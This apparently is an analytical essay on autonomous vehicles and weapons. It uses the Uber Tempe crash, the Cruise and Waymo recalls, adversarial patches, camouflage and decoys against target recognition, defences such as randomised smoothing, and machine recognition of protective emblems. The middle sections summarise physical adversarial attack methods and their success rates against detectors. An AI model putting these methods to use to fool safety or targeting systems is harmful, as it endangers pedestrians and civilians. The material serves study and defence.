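The NTSB does not describe a separate rule checker like Arkin's in Uber's car, but the log shows the input one would have received. Suppose its rule was "if *x* is a pedestrian and *x* is in the car's path, yield to *x*". Pedestrian(*x*) was false in every row of the table, so the rule would never have applied.

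Requiring the car to yield to anything in its path, regardless of label, would have helped very little. The software first placed Herzberg partly in the SUV's path 1.5 seconds before impact, and fully in it 0.3 seconds later. It used a prediction to determine whether she was in the path, and that prediction depended on the label. A rule can therefore depend on a classifier even when it mentions no class of object.

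Treating "other" as a reason to slow down would have worked much earlier, at 5.2 seconds. But roads are full of objects that a car can't classify, such as bushes and plastic bags, and a car that slowed for all of them would be hard to use and might cause rear-end crashes. A narrower rule could slow the car when the label of an object on the road ahead keeps changing. Herzberg's label changed at least seven times in under five seconds, which is good evidence that the software could not reliably classify her. This rule would not help if the classifier kept giving an object the same wrong label.

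Translating traffic law into code also requires care. Arizona requires a pedestrian outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles, so Herzberg did not have the right of way. It separately requires drivers to exercise "due care" to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway. If a programmer encoded only the right-of-way rule, the car would have no duty to yield to her even if it correctly labeled her a pedestrian. The due-care rule covers her, but the term "due care" has doubtful cases and is much harder to write as code.

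### Brakes that waited and a driver who looked away

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had a usable description of the situation, a bicycle directly ahead, which was close enough to the truth. The car still did not brake hard, this time because of its rules for emergencies.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so in an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. After that second, the car braked up to its limits if this would prevent the collision. If it wouldn't, the car sounded an alert and slowed only gently, even though hitting at a lower speed might have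 saved a life.

The suppression alone did not cause the crash. Under Uber's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum (7 m/s² divided by 5 m/s³), and only 1.2 seconds remained. If the car had started braking at once, it could have lost about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph, from a speed of 43 mph. It would still have hit Herzberg, though more slowly. The limits mattered more than the suppression, and police tests found that the SUV could brake considerably harder than the limits allowed.

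The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way of prioritising competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17, mostly by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy and a real Volvo, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

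The factory system used its own sensors and classifier, so it would have provided the independent check that the isolated Patriot crew lacked. Separate systems can still share a blind spot, such as dark clothing at night, but the tests suggest that these two did not.

The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The car gave no alert when the suppression began, and the alert that did sound came 0.2 seconds before the collision. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

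The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The statement of probable cause doesn't mention the system's wrong labels for Herzberg, because the investigators expected a system under development to make mistakes and asked what Uber had done to contain them.

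This is a reasonable way to judge a test programme, but putting the operator first fits poorly with the report's own finding that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and it rarely reviewed video from the cameras pointed at them. Even so, the operator was watching television, which goes well beyond the lapses of attention that Hawley described in Patriot crews.

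### What Uber repaired

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. By then the software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber had removed the one-second suppression, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. It had also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on, and put a second person back in the car.

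Only some of these changes concern perception. Keeping the past positions is probably the most useful, because it makes the prediction less sensitive to mistakes the classifier will keep making.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software and reported that it labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. The result is encouraging but limited, because engineers had spent months on this failure and the new software ought to pass this test. One replay is also little evidence of how the software would handle a person pushing a wheelchair or a shopping trolley. The new version also contained other changes, as the NTSB notes, so the result does not show which repair made the difference.

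### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

The wrong labels in Tempe kept a protective rule from applying, but a wrong label can also trigger a harmful rule, as happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to the recall report Cruise filed the following month, the car's software then misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car followed its rule for side collisions, which was to pull over out of traffic, and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

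Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, since a stopped car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The rule failed because it relied on the type of impact without also requiring evidence that nobody was under the car. It had the same weakness as Arkin's cultural-property ban in the case of an unrecognised cemetery, because it treated a lack of information about a person as if nobody were there.

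Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. The fix works even if the software can't always detect someone under the car, and waiting after a collision usually does little harm. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

The main current case involves Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars passed such buses. In one, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more cases. Waymo updated its software by mid-November 2025, and Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls,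 Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that the formal recall covered 3,067 cars.

In the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a bus moved off again before it had switched off its lights or retracted its arm. The cars had evidently detected something that called for stopping, so they did not simply fail to see the bus. The fault could have been in the rule or in perception. The software may have kept the predicate "signals active" at true but had a faulty rule about when to proceed, or the predicate may have changed to false while the lights were still flashing, much as the label for Herzberg changed. Waymo called it a software issue, which could mean either.

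The source of the error is clearer in one later incident. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past, according to the preliminary NTSB findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The rule to wait for active signals could have been sound, but the remote assistant supplied it with a false predicate.

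This result is awkward for the proposal that a machine should ask a human when it is unsure. The car did the hard part by recognising a doubtful case and stopping, but the human check then removed that protection. It would be better to treat the assistant's answer as one more piece of evidence. The car could then wait if its own cameras still indicated a fair chance that the lights were flashing, though this would cause a short delay.

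Other incidents remain unexplained. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the school district in December to review data on "various light patterns and conditions". The meeting suggests that Waymo suspected a perception problem, but does not establish that there was one. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026 to determine what caused the incidents. It did so because most of them had happened after Waymo declared the repair complete. Either a repair to the wrong link or an incomplete repair to the right one would produce this pattern.

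Two other Waymo recalls are easier to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road may slow but not stop "in response to detecting" a flooded lane. At least in the cases described, the car detected the flooding but responded too weakly. As a stopgap, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. In the other recall, cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. According to the NHTSA notice, the planned update will enable cars to detect when they are in such a zone and avoid entering one, so perception is probably at least part of that problem.

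In January 2026, a student in Santa Monica got out of a car in a queue and moved quickly into the road between two vehicles. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries. As far as investigators have reported, the car neither mislabelled anything nor followed a wrong rule. A classifier can't label a child it can't yet see, so the useful question is whether the car should have been going more slowly past a queue of cars near a school.

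### Crash rates

Waymo's chief safety officer says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and cites more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Raw totals can't show whether this is true, because human drivers also encounter far more school buses. A fair comparison would need violations per encounter, and Waymo's statement that it handles "thousands" of encounters a week across the country is too vague to calculate that rate. On 12 January, though, five other vehicles passed the same bus.

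The evidence on crashes is stronger. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported that the company's driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians over 56.7 million miles than expected from human drivers in the same cities. The researchers are not independent, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason alone, and it makes a repeat of the Tempe crash look much less likely with current cars than with Uber's test fleet.

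Such figures would not have revealed the school-bus fault. Waymo said in January 2026 that none of the incidents under investigation had involved a collision, so they added nothing to its crash rate. The incidents became known because the school district was recording the cars that passed its buses.

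## Adversarial patterns, camouflage and decoys against target recognition

Nobody was trying to deceive the cars in Tempe or Austin, but a weapon's targets have good reason to deceive it, and they control much of what its camera records. An error rate from tests on ordinary images is a poor guide to how the classifier will perform against an enemy, because an enemy who finds one object that it always mislabels can put copies of that object wherever he likes.

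An adversarial input is an object or signal that someone alters on purpose so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers usually find such alterations by optimisation. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, they look for the change δ that does the most damage within a limit ε:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *f* is the classifier, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the network's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker minimises the loss for that label instead. A patch has a different limit, since its colours can change by any amount but only within a small region.

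Very small changes to an image can reverse a classifier's label when many are made at once. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 brightness values, three for each pixel. Take the earlier classifier with raw scores of 2.0 for "combatant" and 1.0 for "civilian", and suppose the gap between them depends on each brightness value with a weight of plus or minus 0.001. Changing every value by 1% of its range, always in the direction that lowers the "combatant" score relative to the "civilian" score, shifts the gap by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1.5, which is enough to reverse the label. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the gap by about 0.004. Real networks are more complicated, but this is why a classifier can pass a test with random noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes deliberately.

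### Hiding a target and inventing one

If a pattern hides a tank from the detector, Arkin's governor never receives the assertion that the system has discriminated a target, so its first check blocks the attack. The army loses a chance to destroy the tank, but the governor does not permit an unlawful attack.

Concealment is much more dangerous when it hides something that should prevent an attack. Suppose an enemy truck is parked beside a market stall, and the stall's patterned awning stops the detector from registering the people around it. The estimator then counts no civilians and may approve a bomb that kills them. This kind of missed protection can happen without anyone intending it. For example, someone who wears a patterned shirt to protest against surveillance cameras might also disappear from the count.

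Making a harmless object look like a target produces a false positive, which passes the first check. It also distorts the proportionality check, because Arkin's governor permits more collateral damage for more important targets. If the classifier labels a plywood model as a rocket launcher of importance 5, the governor will permit a high level of civilian harm to destroy it.

### The turtle and the stop sign

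Early adversarial images were digital files, and many stopped working when someone printed them and photographed them from another angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by searching for a surface pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

maximise E[log *P*(*y*\* | *t*(*x*′))]

Here *x*′ is the altered object's surface, *y*\* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and *t* is a randomly chosen combination of angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. Another term penalises visible differences from the original.

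Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photos, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in two. The same classifier had correctly labelled a printed turtle without the pattern every time. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as intended in 59 photos and correctly in ten.

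A weapon that treats "armed person" as a proxy for "combatant" could make a fatal mistake if its classifier mistook a toy for a rifle. But each photo in this experiment showed one object, which the classifier only had to label, whereas a drone's software would first have to find the toy turtle in a wide view of a village.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and tested a classifier they had trained on 17 kinds of US road sign. In stationary tests, the classifier classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle. When they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, it did so in 84.8% of the sampled video frames.

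A high confidence threshold may stop some attacks, but an army can't count on it. In the stationary tests, confidence in the wrong label never rose above 0.79, so a threshold of 0.8 would have rejected all 15 readings. Against a second classifier, however, stickers produced the intended label, "Speed Limit 80", from 12 of the 15 positions, with confidence above 0.9 in eight of them.

Eykholt and colleagues also cropped each image around the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, the attack on the first classifier produced the intended label about 70% of the time. Jiajun Lu and colleagues tried the altered signs on standard detectors, which have to find the sign as well as label it, and the signs did not fool them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Eykholt's group soon reported an improved version of the attack that did fool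 a detector.

### Patches seen from above

The Dutch research organisation TNO and the Dutch defence ministry tried patches as camouflage for parked aircraft. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues digitally pasted patches onto aircraft in aerial images. The smaller patch covered about 1% of the box around the aircraft. It cut the detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed aircraft and false alarms, to 37.8%. A patch of random noise of the same size left the score at 94.0%.

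They point out that an operator who reviews only the software's detections will never see the hidden aircraft. Such review can therefore remove false alarms but can't recover anything the detector missed. They also cite patches by Aurdal and colleagues that made a classifier label a warship as civilian.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed their patches. They put them on car roofs or laid strips around the cars, and filmed from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone at 60 metres. On average, the detector's score for a patched car dropped to between 20% and 75% of its normal value, depending on the car, the light and the type of patch. The ranking of the two designs reversed outdoors:

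| Average reduction in the detector's score | Roof patch | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Digital test, street scene | 71% | 81% |
| Printed, grey car parked in sun | 75% | 57% |
| Printed, white car parked in sun | 72% | 25% |

The outdoor tests compared patched cars with bare ones, so they don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the roof. In the digital tests, random patterns alone reduced the scores by 22% to 51%, so some of the outdoor effect probably came from covering the roof, whatever the pattern.

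Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that strips on the ground fail more easily than roof patches because small errors in the strips' position change how they line up with the car, while a roof patch moves with the car. Their table of outdoor results comes from Du and colleagues, so it is not a second physical test.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) give more reason to doubt these attacks in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They restricted their patterns to colours that they had measured their printer producing, to the size of a vehicle's roof and to detail that a camera could record from altitude. None of their decals increased the failure rate of any of four detectors by more than 2.6 percentage points over a control of the same size. The decals did better against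 some programs that mark which pixels belong to a vehicle. Against one such program, a decal succeeded 12.7% of the time in simulation, compared with 8.2% for a plain grey square of the same size.

When they tested printed decals, they detected no effect. However, the test could only rule out success rates above 13.3%, so it could not rule out the 12.1% they expected from simulation. They note that Hartnett and colleagues also printed patches for overhead detectors and concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier work suggested.

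Shrestha and colleagues also explain why impressive pictures of such attacks can mislead. Printable patterns designed separately for each of 24 images all worked. A single printable decal meant for every vehicle, altitude and position worked in ten of the same images. A real attacker usually needs the second kind, because he has to print the decal before he knows where the drone will be.

Several recent papers that report successful physical attacks tested them on model cars. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% with a 1:18 scale model, and *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 models. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100%, but from a few images of an 18-centimetre car on a whiteboard with a scene projected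 around it. These tests include real light and a real camera, but not haze, vibration or a moving drone.

The evidence for transfer is stronger nearer the ground. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its printed patches kept working in real scenes. Distance can still weaken a patch's effect. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a person detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to nine metres.

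### Infrared and radar

A thermal camera records heat, so a printed colour pattern has little effect on it. Attackers have to change how warm a surface appears. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) tested cold patches with smooth, curved shapes against infrared pedestrian detectors and reports a 92.59% success rate in physical experiments. The aerial decals did far worse. The thermal result matters for weapons because soldiers often rely on thermal cameras at night, but pedestrian detectors usually work at street distances, so the figure doesn't apply directly to a drone.

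The evidence on radar comes mostly from simulation. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated physical changes to targets in synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes collected along a flight path. The attack fooled the recognition system 99.2% of the time when the attacker knew the angles from which the radar would view the target. The rate dropped to 37.0% when the training examples were 90 degrees apart. The paper leaves better attacks on unknown models to future work.

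Radar recognition can also fail without an adversary. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) observe in *SRAW-Attack* that these systems tend to rely too heavily on the background around a target. A classifier that partly recognises the field around a tank may therefore fail when the same tank is in a different field. Their attack, by contrast, requires warping the radar image itself, which an enemy on the ground can't normally do.

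### Cardboard boxes and wooden launchers

People can deceive a detector without an optimised pattern. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre retells a story from an official at DARPA. Engineers spent six days training a detector on Marines who walked around in front of it, then challenged eight Marines to approach it from about 300 metres away and touch it without being detected. The detector missed all eight, including two who somersaulted the whole way, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed up as a fir tree.

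This is an anecdote about one prototype. The detector missed the box because the engineers had trained it on people walking, and a moving box doesn't look like a person walking. The test is evidence only about machine recognition. A human guard would almost certainly have noticed a box crossing open ground with giggling coming from inside, because he would have wondered why it was moving.

The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden decoys of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The figure came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in advertising success. Russian drones had found the decoys, and ships in the Black Sea had fired on their reported positions. The account does not suggest that software chose the targets, so the people who examined the drone footage seem to have mistaken the decoys for real launchers.

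Satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained in 2024 that tyres make it harder for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. A person can still recognise the bombers in the same images. Whether the tyres diverted any missiles is not publicly known.

Optimised patterns can make a vehicle easier for people to find. *VFACamou* (2026), which tries to design clothing that deceives both drones' detectors and human observers, criticises earlier patterns because people notice them easily. A bright patch on a truck's roof may defeat the software but catch the eye of anyone watching the video. A person who watches the original footage can therefore provide a useful check against these patterns, but human review is almost useless if the software forwards only its detections.

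The law of war generally permits camouflage and decoys, but not faking a protective sign. An army therefore has to expect camouflage and decoys even from opponents who obey the law.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data. In its standard form, engineers look for the weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst permitted change:

minimise over θ: E[max *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*)], where the maximum is over changes with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

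At each step of adversarial training, the software searches for a change that fools the current network, then adjusts the weights so that this change no longer works. The trained network is harder to fool with the kinds of change used in training, but it may still fail against a larger patch, a different material or a cardboard box.

The training can also lower a detector's confidence on ordinary images. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a version for aerial car detectors that must learn from little data. In a test with small moving model cars and no attack, a detector trained this way had an average confidence of 0.65, lower than that of detectors without the training. That is above the usual threshold of 0.5, but a governor with a threshold of 0.9 would have treated those cars as unidentified. Leaving an object unidentified is cautious when the label would make it a target, but not when the label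 would protect it, as "ambulance" would.

Other defences look for suspicious patches and erase them from the image before the detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared several in physical tests and found that one, PAD, tended to mistake people for patches. In a weapon, this defence could erase a civilian from the image the governor uses to estimate casualties. A safer design would keep the original image and treat a suspected patch as a reason to hold fire.

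### Several kinds of sensor

*AdvDyn* (2026), a paper on infrared attacks, notes that patterns designed for visible light are ineffective against thermal cameras. An army can exploit this weakness by fitting both sensors and comparing their labels. A wooden launcher that looks convincing in daylight may be recognizable as a decoy on a thermal camera because it has no warm engine.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the system combines the labels. Suppose an enemy's deception fools the camera half the time and the thermal sensor one time in five, independently. If the governor permits an attack only when both sensors report a target, a decoy succeeds with a probability of 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. But to hide a real tank, the enemy needs to fool only one sensor, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. The rule therefore reduces attacks on decoys but misses many real targets.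 For protective labels the rule should be reversed, so that either sensor can block an attack by reporting a civilian.

The weak assumption here is that the sensors fail independently. A heated decoy could fool both, and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) mentions earlier work by the same group that attacked infrared and visible-light detectors at the same time. Even so, the enemy has to build a better and more expensive decoy, which makes sensor diversity the most useful of these defences against false targets.

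### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, unlike most defences, comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard bound in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the label the classifier returns most often. The noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ on a scale where brightness values run from 0 to 1.

With two labels, let *p* be the probability that the classifier returns the winning label for a noisy copy. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the vote can shift. In the worst case, the probability of the winning label drops to

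Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The label can't change until this reaches one half, which happens when ‖δ‖ equals

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33, so *R* is about 1.16. No change smaller than this can alter the label, however much the attacker knows about the network. In practice, engineers estimate a lower bound for *p* from many noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence.

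A radius of 1.16 is small. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,000 brightness values in the earlier image, each value can change by about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital photo. Turning a single pixel from black to white exceeds the radius, because its three brightness values each change by 1, which makes the size of the change √3, or about 1.73. Changing each of the 1,200 values in a 20-by-20-pixel patch by 0.5 produces a change of size √(1,200 × 0.25), or about 17, roughly 15 times the radius.

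More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p* but makes images harder to classify, so *p* usually falls. Cohen and colleagues could certify correct labels for only 49% of ImageNet test images, even for changes no larger than 0.5. Other researchers have proved bounds for patches up to a fixed size. Adhikari and colleagues noted in 2020 that those methods were for classifying whole images and that detecting objects would be harder.

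The guarantee also doesn't cover decoys, because the proof shows only that the label stays the same near a given image, not that the label is correct. If the smoothed classifier labels a wooden decoy "launcher" with *p* = 0.99, the proof shows that small changes to the image will leave that wrong label in place.

### How much an attacker has to know

Athalye and colleagues, Eykholt and colleagues, and Du and colleagues all gave the attacker full access to the network. This is a sensible way to test for the worst case, but an army can keep its classifier secret, at least for a while. The experiments therefore don't prove that an enemy can defeat any governor, though critics of autonomous weapons sometimes treat adversarial attacks as proof of this.

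Keeping a detector secret is only a partial defence. Du and colleagues point out that a detector may come from public code, or that an attacker may take a copy apart, as an enemy could with a drone that crashed intact. An attacker can also train a substitute. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes how Papernot and colleagues trained a second network to imitate one they couldn't inspect, then designed attacks against the imitation, many of which also worked on the original. *ColorFD* (2026) proposes an attack on aerial detectors that uses small squares of plain colour and needs no inside knowledge, but acknowledges that making attacks both effective and physically feasible remains a primary challenge in the field.

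The results for radar angles and single images suggest that the attacker also needs to know the viewing conditions. A pattern that fools the classifier doesn't defeat a rule that ignores the classifier. If the governor forbids attacks outside a kill box and takes its position from reliable navigation equipment, painting a bus to look like a tank won't get the bus attacked outside it.

Making a decoy requires much less knowledge, because the maker only needs to know what the real target looks like. But decoys can fool people too, so they aren't an objection to machines in particular. A fair test would show the same decoys, under the same conditions, to the weapon and to the soldiers who would otherwise choose the target. The turtle and the cardboard box suggest that machines would make some mistakes that almost no person would make, while the wooden launchers suggest that people would do badly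 on other decoys.

Machines that run identical software can all make the same mistake at once, a disadvantage that an average error rate doesn't show. Suppose 100 human crews each have a 10% chance of mistaking a decoy for a launcher, and their mistakes are independent. About ten crews will fire at it, and the chance that more than 20 do is under 1%. If 100 drones run identical software, a pattern with a 10% chance of fooling that software will usually fool none of them, but one time in ten it could fool them all. Engineers can then correct every drone with one update, if someone recognises the mistake before the drones fire.

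## Recognising the red cross and other protective signs

The law of war lets an army build wooden rocket launchers to fool a drone, but it forbids painting a red cross on a real launcher. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a safeguard called "minimally just" AI, which relies on protective signs like the red cross. People would choose the target, and the weapon's only ethical task would be to abort the attack if it recognised something protected that they did not expect. That could be a red cross, a place on a stored list of protected sites or a signal of surrender.

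Galliott and Scholz contrast this with "maximally just" AI, and give Arkin's governor as the most advanced example. Their weapon needs only a short list of fixed bans, while Arkin's governor also has to judge proportionality. They consider maximally just AI optional and possibly harmful, because more complex reasoning leaves more room for fatal errors.

### Why a sign looks easier than a combatant

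The red cross has a fixed appearance. *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (D'Cunha and Vignati, 2026) explains that the design is the Swiss flag with its colours reversed, and had to be simple enough for people to reproduce quickly in wartime. Annotators will rarely disagree about whether a clear photograph contains a red cross, but they often can't tell from a photograph whether a man with a rifle is a combatant. Signals of surrender are harder to recognise than emblems because they vary and take time to perform.

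The proposal also fails more safely than a weapon that picks its own targets. The check can cancel an attack but can't start one, so a weapon that doesn't recognise a red cross continues its attack, as an ordinary missile would.

This holds only if people stay as careful as they were before. Suppose a force mistakenly aims ten missiles a year at marked hospitals, and the check recognises the emblem eight times in ten, so that two missiles hit instead of ten. If officers rely on the check and their mistakes rise to 60 a year, 12 missiles hit, which is worse than having no check. At this recognition rate, the benefit disappears once the officers' mistakes multiply by five. The risk is realistic, because the Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust their system.

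Galliott and Scholz asked in 2018 why weapons with advanced seekers could not already recognise protective signs. Just Security's 2026 analysis, *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, reports that the US Defense Department still has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers. It proposes that testers fail any algorithm that recommends a strike where a protected emblem is present. It also suggests, without direct evidence, that training data largely omits the emblems.

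### People and places without an emblem

Galliott and Scholz list tragedies that such weapons might prevent, including one in which a guided bomb hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. But passenger trains carry no protective sign, and neither do the farmer with his rifle or the shoppers at a market stall. To save the train's passengers, the weapon would have to recognise trains and work out that people were aboard, which is much closer to the general problem that the proposal was meant to avoid.

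Many aid workers use only their own organisation's logo. In April 2024, Israeli forces struck a marked convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza and killed seven people. A detector trained on the red cross would not have recognised the charity's logo. According to Just Security, aid groups can also resemble military units, because they travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds and stay in regular radio contact.

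A hospital may be protected by law even if it displays no emblem, because the emblem only makes that protection visible. The annex to Additional Protocol I on identification makes clear that its rules do not themselves establish the right to protection. An army may have good reason to leave a field hospital unmarked, for example if a large red cross would reveal where its troops are. D'Cunha and Vignati write that the authority responsible for the hospital decides when and where to display the emblem.

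A governor can therefore use the rule "if *x* carries a protective emblem, hold fire", but can't derive from it "if *x* carries no emblem, *x* is unprotected". If *x* carries no emblem, the governor should leave the predicate "protected" at unknown. Galliott and Scholz's weapon does not make this false inference, because people have already chosen the target. However, a commander could still make it by treating the absence of an abort as confirmation that the target was lawful.

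### Missing a red cross from the air

An emblem can be too far away for a missile's camera to resolve. Suppose the camera produces an image 640 pixels wide and has a 10-degree field of view. At five kilometres, the image covers a strip about 875 metres across, so each pixel covers about 1.4 metres and a one-metre cross on an ambulance is smaller than a pixel. At 500 metres, the cross is about seven pixels wide, which a good classifier might recognise, but a missile flying at 250 metres per second has only two seconds left to turn away. A ten-metre cross on a hospital roof is also about seven pixels wide at five kilometres, 20 seconds before impact. Checking for emblems is therefore much more promising for hospitals than for ambulances.

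Some weapons have no sensor that can detect a painted emblem. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler et al., 2024) describes the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches an area about 150 metres in radius and attacks without human confirmation of the target. It tests an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if two of the three match. Armies often use the same armoured vehicle for combat units and medics, and only a small painted emblem distinguishes them. An armoured ambulance of this kind could therefore match on all three tests.

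Weapons that have cameras can also miss emblems in the dark. The Israeli military's inquiry into the World Central Kitchen strike found that the drone's camera could not pick out the logos on the vehicles' roofs at night. Special materials can make an emblem visible in infrared, but that helps only if the hospital has them and the weapon's classifier is trained to recognise emblems made from them.

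### What the law forbids

Article 38 of Additional Protocol I forbids improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and the other signs and signals that the treaties provide for. It also forbids deliberate misuse of other recognised protective signs, such as the flag of truce. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that he is entitled to legal protection, or must grant it, while intending to betray that belief. The article's examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

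Using a fake red cross is perfidy under Article 37 only if someone uses the deception to kill, injure or capture an enemy, as when a gun crew under a red cross lets a helicopter come close and then shoots it down. Hiding an ammunition depot under a red cross breaks Article 38 even if nobody is hurt. Galliott and Scholz are therefore not quite right to classify the use of a fake red cross to avoid a lawful attack as perfidy under Article 37.

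Galliott and Scholz mention the worry that someone might paint a red cross that a weapon's seeker recognises but people can't see. It is unclear whether a pattern optimised in this way would legally count as an emblem. States could settle this by agreeing that the ban on misusing emblems covers anything designed to make a machine register a protective sign.

### Why fakes endanger real hospitals

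A false emblem blocks a lawful attack, and the enemy then has a reason to make more of them. A simple example shows how this can affect a commander who cares about hospitals but also wants to destroy targets. Holding fire scores 0. Attacking a marked building scores a gain *g* if the emblem is fake and a loss *h* if the building is a real hospital. If a share *f* of marked buildings are fakes, the expected score of attacking is

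*f g* − (1 − *f*) *h*

This is positive when *f* is greater than *h*/(*g* + *h*). The values below are invented:

| Commander's situation | *g* | *h* | Attacking pays if fakes exceed | Number of fakes at that point, with 20 real hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary target | 10 | 100 | 91% | 200 |
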